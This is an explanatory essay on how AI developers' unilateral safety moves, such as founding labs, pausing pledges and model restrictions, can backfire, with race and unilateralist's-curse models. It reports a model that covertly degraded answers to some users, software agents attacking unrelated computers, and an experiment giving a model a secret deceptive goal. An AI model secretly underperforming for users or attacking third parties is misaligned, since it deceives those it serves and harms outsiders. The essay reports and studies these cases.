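# How safety-motivated unilateralism by AI developers can defeat its own aims

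## What a unilateral safety move is, and when it defeats itself

Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes act alone to make the technology less dangerous. Some founded laboratories so that a careful group would reach powerful AI first. Others released models early to let society adapt, promised to pause, turned away customers, or limited what their models will do. Critics, and sometimes the companies themselves, argue that such moves can increase the danger they were meant to reduce.

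Three companies appear in most of the cases. OpenAI launched in 2015 as a nonprofit and later made ChatGPT. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) put its value at $852 billion. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and has built much of its public identity on putting safety first. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, grew out of a research firm that started in 2010 and that Google bought in 2014. All three work at the frontier, meaning their models are among the most capable at a given time.

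In June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 with a hidden restriction. When users asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building systems to train a large language model, the company's safeguards made the answers worse without telling them. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the safety document released with the model. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate" its terms of service. Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who wrote that this "secret sabotage" raised the status of the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologised the next day and made the restriction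 visible. It had wanted to slow down less careful developers, but it may have given an argument to people who distrust all safety measures.

### The terms

A move is unilateral when a developer makes it without the agreement of rivals, governments or the public. Anthropic (2026) made a similar distinction when it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models' capabilities are. It treated safeguards as unilateral when it requires them only for its own models, and as multilateral when other companies or governments require them too. Obeying a law is therefore not a unilateral move. A move is still unilateral if the company consults outsiders but remains free to ignore their objections. Some promises are borderline, such as the commitments in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that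 the company wrote alone but that apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

A move counts as safety-motivated if the developer gave reducing AI risk as a reason when it acted, either in public or in records that surfaced later. Safety need not be the only reason or the main one. A stricter test would exclude nearly every case, because frontier companies also have investors to satisfy.

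A move is self-defeating when it leaves the developer's stated aim worse served than if the developer had not made it. This test is counterfactual because AI risk can also rise for reasons unrelated to the move, which a before-and-after comparison would not separate out. The test also uses the developer's own aim, whether or not that aim is the right one. For example, in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, complains that Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms. She is disputing Anthropic's aim, and she could be entirely right even if none of its moves defeated themselves.

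Unilateral moves that are each sound can also defeat their shared aim when combined. Suppose each new safety-minded lab is a little more careful than the ones before it, but also adds a competitor. Every founder may be right about their own lab, and the added competition may still reduce safety overall.

### What self-defeat is not

Claims of this kind have a long history outside AI. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) used the term "perverse effect" for the claim that a policy pushes society in the opposite direction from the one its supporters intended. He distinguished this from falling short of a goal, unexpected downsides, and "futility", where an attempt at change leaves everything as it was. People arguing about AI companies describe all four outcomes, often using the same word, "backfired".

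Harm to the developer or to outsiders is the outcome most easily mistaken for self-defeat. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US Department of War full access to Claude, objecting to language that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), limits military agencies' and defence contractors' use of its products. The refusal hurt Anthropic, but it defeated itself only if it left surveillance and autonomous weapons less constrained. Outsiders can be harmed too. A former Anthropic researcher, Behnam Neyshabur, complained that Fable 5's limits would hold back work on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. That would be a serious harm, but it would not make the limits self-defeating, because they were never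 meant to prevent it.

The Pentagon dispute also suggests what a futile refusal would look like. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concluded that when one company refuses, another is likely to step in. The refusal was futile if the military ended up with the same capabilities, under the same limits, that it would have had anyway. It was self-defeating only if it left the military with looser limits. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use.

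Some moves fail for reasons they did not cause. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of the RSP's capability thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. By February 2026 it conceded that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Meanwhile, government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic's policy caused neither the unclear evidence nor the political shift, so it fell short of its aim but did not defeat itself.

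Hirschman's warning about claims of perverse effects also applies to this subject. He wrote that the argument is popular because it is "simple, intriguing, and devastating (if true)", and that the people who use it usually endorse the goal of the policy they criticize, "sincerely or otherwise". *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) argues that evidence sometimes supports such claims, but that they are often speculation. Hirschman also noticed that it is hard to call the same reform both counterproductive and ineffective. For example, a critic who calls a safety pledge an empty gesture can't easily also claim that it sped up a race.

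### Steps forward and acts of restraint

Founding a lab or releasing a model adds something that other people have to respond to. Such moves go wrong in different ways from acts of restraint, such as pausing, refusing a customer or restricting a model.

Sam Altman argued for a step forward in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, months before they and others launched OpenAI. He thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email). Google already owned DeepMind, whose success was probably one of the major reasons for OpenAI's founding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

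A step like this does harm when it succeeds, because rivals hurry to catch up with a lab that builds strong models. Releasing a model has the same effect, as with the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Such a step is also hard to reverse, because the staff, investors and published results remain even if the lab changes its mind.

A developer's restraint can do harm by letting less careful developers take the lead. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions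 to avoid slowing development* notes that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Altman's email and Anthropic's revised policy both rest on the premise that others will build powerful AI regardless. The premise makes founding a lab look responsible and pausing one look reckless, so it supports building in both cases. It may be true, but because it suits a company that sells models, it deserves more scrutiny than a premise that goes against the company's interests.

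Some moves combine the two kinds. Anthropic released a more capable model, Fable 5, and also tried to stop others from using it to build their own models. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected to this combination. He argued that the leading lab could still use its best model for frontier research while holding everyone else back, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

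### Four routes

A safety move speeds up AI development when it gives rivals a reason to hurry. Developers in a race gain from being first, so each has a reason to spend less time on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that this would divert both time and resources from safety research. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who lagged were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The players were not running AI companies, but the result suggests that even a careful lab's lead could make its pursuers careless.

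A precedent does harm when others reuse a move, or the reasoning behind it, for ends its maker would reject. Anthropic's revised RSP may set such a precedent. In a passage that Axios quoted, the company says it will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A rival could copy that exit clause without the safety work that surrounds it.

Backlash is a hostile reaction that lowers support for safety measures beyond the one people objected to. Anger at Fable 5's hidden limits becomes backlash if it also makes people more likely to dismiss other safety measures as a cover for monopoly, as Ball feared it would.

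A legitimacy deficit exists when people do not accept a company's right to make a decision, however good the decision is. After a 2026 trial over OpenAI's origins, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told reporters that the future of AI still depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). If people see safety rules as that group's private arrangement, they may suspect that the industry has shaped even sound legislation to serve itself (regulatory capture).

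### Four questions for every case

1. What was the stated aim? Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5 system card that it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Behind that narrow aim stands a broader one, a world in which AI development goes safely. A move can serve the first and damage the second, and it is easy for a company to defend itself on the narrow aim while critics attack on the broad one.

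2. What was the causal path to harm? Each link needs its own evidence. For Fable 5, the anger and the reversal are on record. The further link, from anger to weaker support for other safety measures, rests on the judgement of commentators such as Ball.

3. What would have happened otherwise? Fable 5 is unusual in having an obvious alternative. Anthropic already told users when its cybersecurity and biology safeguards diverted a request, and it could have done the same here from the start. Compared with that, secrecy bought about a day of hidden protection at the price of some trust. Compared with having no restriction at all, the verdict is less clear, because the visible version remains in force. Most cases are harder. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to the RSP within months of its first publication, and Anthropic counts this as a success for its "race to the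 top", the idea that a careful company at the frontier leads rivals to adopt its practices. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, answers that shared regulatory pressure could explain the convergence equally well. The same doubt hangs over claims of harm: a rival that hurried after a launch may have been about to hurry anyway.

4. What good did the move do? Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, and with helping to inform early AI policy, including laws in California and New York that require developers to publish their risk frameworks. A move defeats itself only if the harm to its aim outweighs this kind of benefit to the same aim. One bad effect, however well documented, does not settle the matter.

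### When safety and profit point the same way

Taking a company's stated aim at face value doesn't settle whether the company meant it. Anthropic had a safety reason for limiting Fable 5, but it also noted that its terms of service already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude. A spokesperson later added that the company did not want foreign adversaries to erode America's lead in chips and software, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. A company that cared only about safety, or only about market share, could have imposed the same restriction, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, allowed that the motive might be a bit of both and thought the restriction legitimate either way.

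Rivals and observers form their own interpretations of a developer's motives. When Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos, as too dangerous for general release, Sam Altman, who runs a competing company, described the approach as "fear-based marketing", though he granted that some of the safety concerns were real (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). An analysis from Fudan University reports that observers connected Anthropic's later call for an industry-wide slowdown with its approaching stock market listing. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) places the withholding of the model, the call for a slowdown, the model's release and the filing for a listing within six months. That sequence is equally consistent with a company using fear to sell shares and with one that believed in the danger and thought it needed the money to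 stay at the frontier.

Even private documents may not settle what a developer's motives were. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its nonprofit mission. OpenAI replied that Musk wanted to help his own AI company, xAI. The three-week trial in 2026 produced hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails and diary entries. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide what anyone had intended.

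A move is better evidence when the company loses something by making it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in 2023 that policymakers look for "costly signals", statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it backs down. A public promise to test models is one example, since breaking it damages the company's reputation. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is related evidence, because the company held to its position and lost business as a result. The inference is still uncertain. CSET cautions that commercial actors may assess losses differently from governments, and a company that loses one customer over a principle may gain others who admire it.

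## Two models of how well-meant action can raise risk

A developer can be sincere about safety and still make the world more dangerous. It might misjudge a decision that its peers got right, or it might add to competition that makes everyone less careful. Researchers have built small mathematical models of both possibilities. The models are crude, but they show which assumptions the conclusion depends on, some of which fit AI companies better than others.

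### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them could take some consequential step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, most of the group will probably notice and hold back, but it still happens if a single member misjudges it. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

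Suppose the true value of the step is −1, where zero means it makes no difference to the common good. Each person's estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. People go ahead only if they think the value is positive, which requires overestimating it by more than 1 and happens about 16% of the time. If N people decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^N, or about 58% for five people and 82% for ten. Nobody is greedy or reckless, and the errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the pessimistic errors have no effect.

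The problem is worst when the step is only slightly harmful on balance. If the step were twice as harmful, at least one of five people would go ahead only about 11% of the time. The problem also shrinks if people tend to make the same mistakes. If all five shared a single error, the chance that any of them would go ahead would be no higher than for one person. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so errors at frontier companies probably have some common origins, and the figures for independent actors are likely too high for these companies.

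One of the paper's historical examples closely resembles the reasoning of AI founders. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction of unprecedented power and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he chose badly.

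The model also assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. This is reasonable for publishing a discovery, which becomes equally public whoever publishes it. It is less reasonable for founding a careful AI lab, because the founders believe it matters a great deal who builds the technology. A version of the curse may still apply to them, because of all the people who might start such a lab, those who do probably have the highest opinion of their own carefulness.

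### Remedies, and the case for dissent

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should reduce their willingness to do so by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They describe three ways to follow this principle.

The most natural remedy is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before deciding, but this takes time, and well-informed people often still disagree. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.

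They can also discount their own optimism by asking what it would mean if everyone else had considered the step and decided against it. Suppose that the true values of possible steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates have errors of the same size. Then members of a pair should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and members of a group of four only on an estimate above 1. For four people facing a step worth −1, raising the bar from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone takes it from about 50% to about 9%. A step worth +1 would still happen 94% of the time. But people are poor at this kind of calculation, and they may not know how many others are in their position.

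Finally, they can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any neutral rule would help, even letting the tallest person choose, but a majority vote does much better. With five people and a step worth −1, at least three would vote for it only about 3% of the time. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when a large group stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

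Bostrom and colleagues warn that if only those capable of taking a step can vote on it, the result will be biased towards taking it, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the capability. This is a serious problem for AI, because many people who think nobody should build frontier models have for that reason never tried to build one. A vote among the companies would exclude them, along with everyone else the technology affects.

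Other critics think conformity is the greater danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Conformity and Dissent* (2002) that people who conform withhold what they know, which deprives society of information it needs. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting against prevailing opinion, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It adds that dissenters already face many obstacles, from lost funding to prison, so giving them another reason to defer would mostly slow progress.

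Bostrom and colleagues concede a good deal of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among officials with the same security clearance. They reply that the public might have voted differently, and that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority. This defence is reasonable, but it requires anyone applying the principle to know whether the surrounding culture already favours holding back, and an industry that rewards being first probably does not.

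One commenter on the forum post recommends that people "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which keeps most of what the critics value. A developer can publish its disagreement with its peers at little risk to anyone else. Another commenter points out that the argument works only if everyone is judging the common good. Some of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had been involved in the conduct the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that leaking was wrong. The same caution applies to any consensus among AI companies, because they have investors.

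Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but pointed out that institutions often catch an individual's mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing are designed to find side effects. The curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where there is no such check. Armstrong thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, belonged in all three categories.

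### A pause needs everyone

One developer is enough to release a dangerous capability, but an industry-wide pause fails if any developer refuses to join. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to free the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays in the underworld.

The same arithmetic applies to a pause worth +1, if the developers' errors are as before. Each developer has about an 84% chance of recognizing that the pause is worthwhile, but the chance that all five recognize it is only about 42%.

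| Number of developers | A step worth −1 happens (one is enough) | A pause worth +1 happens (all must join) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 71% |
| 5 | 58% | 42% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |

In both cases the mistakes favour more development. A risky step happens if the most optimistic developer chooses to take it, and a pause happens only if the developer least convinced of the danger agrees to it. Refusing a customer works like a pause, because the customer needs only one willing supplier.

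A majority vote would help here too. Three or more of the five developers would support the worthwhile pause about 97% of the time. But any developers who voted against it would have to stop as well, and a company that has only promised to pause has no power to make them. Requiring unanimity does have one advantage, because all five developers would join a bad pause, worth −1, only about once in ten thousand tries.

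Real pauses are less all-or-nothing than this. If the leading developer stops alone, the frontier may advance more slowly for a while, which could have some value. How much depends on what its rivals do next. The unilateralist's curse does not cover their response, because it describes people who are not competing.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

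A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest version, none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team trims its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then avoids the loss e. But the trim also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. These two effects balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

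At µ = 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in skill by dropping all its precautions. If enmity is also at its maximum, the formula gives a 50% risk of disaster for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Halving enmity lowers the risk for five teams to 60%, and in a two-team race both teams take every precaution. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model, and so does a higher µ, which makes skill matter more relative to skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects.

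Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. Two teams with maximum enmity and µ = 2 take full precautions if nobody knows anyone's capability. If each team knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a team that finds itself weak takes fewer precautions to improve its chance of winning. If everyone knows everything, the risk rises to 42%, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. When enmity and µ are both low, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is still safest. A developer that publishes its models' capabilities as a safety measure could therefore also raise the risk, by showing rivals how close they are. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that teams that hide their progress find it harder to reach agreements.

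Founding a new lab adds a team to the race, which usually raises the risk. One exception is when no team knows its own capability or any other's, and skill matters so much that µ is at least e times the number of teams, counting the newcomer. All the teams then still take full precautions. If µ = 3 and e = 0.5, for example, up to six teams can race at no risk.

The other exception arises when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the model's formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.6% for three. Adding more teams soon raises the risk again, to about 17% with ten. When µ is only 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

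It is hard to know which of these conditions is closest to the real industry. Frontier companies release AI systems that anyone can test, so they know a good deal about each other, and in the model an extra team always adds risk under full knowledge. But the founders of a safety-minded lab would object that the model leaves them out, because it gives every team the same preferences, so a newcomer cannot care more about avoiding disaster than the existing teams do.

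### What people did in a simulated race

Armstrong and colleagues worked out what perfectly calculating teams would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied how real people behaved in a simpler race. They recruited 471 participants online, paired them and told each pair that they represented two companies competing for technological supremacy. After exclusions and dropouts, they analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

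In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2 but risked losing everything earned in the task. That risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

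The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time. People's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, also did not predict how they raced.

The result in the title came from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player had fallen behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. Race theorists would expect this, but the evidence is thin. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out a player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being further behind was associated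 with slightly lower odds of choosing it again.

The opponent's previous choice was a stronger predictor. In one version of the analysis, players had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In the statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, which allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed significance. The researchers caution that none of these associations proves cause and effect.

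If people do copy their opponents, this could help or hurt a careful developer, because rivals would copy both its restraint and its corner-cutting. Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on restraint spreading in roughly this way. In the follow-up model, the most successful strategy depended on the maximum risk. At 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. At 90%, it was to start with Safe and then copy. So a safe first move is more likely to succeed if developers believe that the danger to themselves is large.

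The participants played for a few pounds, and an Unsafe choice could wipe out only the winner's own earnings. AI companies face a different situation if the worst outcome would harm everyone, including a developer that had taken every precaution.

### When two rivals would both pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests the common claim that a country can only lose by pausing. Its model centres on a shared catastrophe. Most of the researchers are from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

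Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose that number in light of expert surveys, which vary widely. A state that pauses takes full precautions and loses ground to a racing rival, but it can still win, so "pause" here is closer to slow, careful development than to stopping.

Four quantities determine the result. The capability gap measures how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner gets them all. The harm from losing control, C, is measured relative to the value of a safe win, which is set to 1. Both states suffer this harm, whoever caused it. Roussel and colleagues describe the fourth quantity, technological uncertainty (σ), as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas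 one side always wins, so σ behaves more like luck. A larger σ makes a lead less decisive.

These values determine which of four situations the states are in. Suppose they are level, the winner takes all and σ is 0.1. If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, which the paper calls Preemption. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which it calls Safe Harmony. If C is between those values, the situation is Trust, where each state would pause if it were sure the other would, and would race otherwise. An assurance pledge, a promise that takes effect only once enough others have made it, is designed for that situation.

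The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead of the other. The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. With a lead of 0.2, slightly more than a state gains by racing against a paused rival, the formulas give Subversion for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6. Above that range, both pause. A mutual pause therefore becomes certain at a much lower C with a clear leader than between equals, where C must reach 8.9.

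Less hostile rivals also find it easier to stop. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two evenly matched states are certain to race only when C is below about 0.8, and certain to pause when C is above about 5.9. Between those values, the outcome again depends on trust. More uncertainty has a similar effect. When σ is 0.2 and the winner takes all, the two thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

These thresholds look low. If losing control could mean human extinction, C would presumably be far more than nine times the value of winning, and two rational states would already have paused. Roussel and colleagues answer that states act on the danger they perceive, and cite surveys and government summits as signs that this perception is growing. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they acknowledge that current investment suggests the major powers still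 expect more benefit than harm from racing. They add that a lack of trust, or of ways to verify compliance, could prevent a pause even if both sides wanted one.

In this model, a state that pauses alone can lose the race as a result, but its pause never raises the risk of catastrophe. If a leader with a lead of 0.2 pauses while the laggard races, its chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%. The risk of catastrophe also falls, from 15% to about 6%, because the winner is now more likely than not to be careful. Even when neither state has a lead, one state's pause lowers the risk from 15% to about 12%.

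That result depends on the racing states being equally dangerous. Suppose instead that a careful developer would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time if it won, and its rival 30% of the time. If each has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is 17.5%. If the careful developer then pauses, making its own work perfectly safe but raising the rival's chance of winning to 80%, the overall risk rises to 24%. So when a company argues that pausing would hand the lead to someone worse, the argument depends on how much worse the rival is and how much the pause improves the rival's chances, and companies rarely estimate either.

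### What the models leave out

In both race models, safety only slows a developer down. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, objected that teams have their own reasons to be safe, because an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful. If customers prefer models that follow instructions and don't leak their data, a careful company could earn more and move faster, and founding one might improve the whole industry.

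But customers mainly pay to avoid harm to themselves. Aditya Sinha makes this point in The New Indian Express about an incident in the summer of 2026, when a group of OpenAI's software agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. The victims were third parties, so the damage would not have affected any customer's choice of supplier. The market probably rewards some kinds of safety strongly but does little about the large, shared risks in these models.

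The models also assume that everyone wants to win the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, a developer that hurries to stay ahead of China may help create the competitor it fears. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single decision-maker, but they acknowledge that elections and internal rivalries can push real governments towards short-term choices. Their model also ends when one side succeeds, although the loser might carry on and build a dangerous system later.

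Governments can also change the rules during the race. *Racing to the Precipice* has no regulator, but *To regulate or not* (2019) set up a race model for studying regulation, which distinguishes races that will finish soon from those that will finish much later. Interventions can also be less orderly, as in a board game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), where players act as governments and technology companies. According to the game's developers, the companies tend to stress safety when they talk to governments and often neglect it internally. In the game, governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI.

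## Founding a new lab to make AI safer

People who feared AI founded several of the companies now building the most capable systems. OpenAI's founders started it because they did not want Google to build powerful AI first, and Anthropic's founders started their own lab because they had lost faith in OpenAI. Critics argue that these labs created much of the competition their founders now call dangerous. The founders reply that the competition was coming anyway and that they have made it safer.

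### Four foundings

When DeepMind's founders started it in 2010, there was no leading AI lab for them to distrust. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, and one of them, Shane Legg, told an interviewer in 2011 that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. By 2015 DeepMind belonged to Google and had become the lab that others feared.

In the email that led to OpenAI, Altman asked Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages that followed. In June 2015 Altman wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and proposed that five people, including Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology whenever the right use was unclear. That November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

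Musk's emails are mostly about who would control AI. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled his fear that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people can.) A second strong lab is a direct remedy for the danger of one company controlling AI. OpenAI still makes this argument. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". But a second lab also adds to the danger of an accident at a lab in a hurry. OpenAI's founders feared both dangers, so founding it could have reduced one while increasing the other.

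They heard this objection as early as January 2016, when a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published emails, warned Musk that giving away OpenAI's research "may increase the risk to the world". Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

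Anthropic's founders, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI in 2021. Several former employees told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Altman (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

The founders also believed that useful safety research requires advanced models. Some experiments, for example, need a model capable of deception. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes one from 2023. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wanted to give a version of Claude the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" and then see whether standard training would remove the deception.

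Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would release no product before a safe superintelligence, and that this would shield their work from commercial pressure. They also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The announcement criticised no rival by name, but the remark about commercial pressure plainly applied to OpenAI, which Sutskever had just left.

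### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI once had a policy for the problem of several careful labs racing each other. Its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, expressed concern that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. The company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, in a clause reproduced in the blog post *Their principles*. A typical trigger for this promise would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, according to Desmarais (2026) in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*.

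If every lab had made and kept this promise, a new lab would have added a competitor only until one lab came close to success and the others joined it. Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams for the same reason. But rivals could hardly plan around OpenAI's promise, because OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to success, and it would make that decision when it had the most to lose by conceding.

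OpenAI never announced that it had invoked the clause. In November 2023 its board, which had just dismissed Altman, approached Anthropic about a merger, but no merger followed and Altman soon returned. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, and Desmarais found that it did not mention stepping aside for another project. The company now expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it does not promise to stop competing. OpenAI's *Our principles* also describes the company as "a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago".

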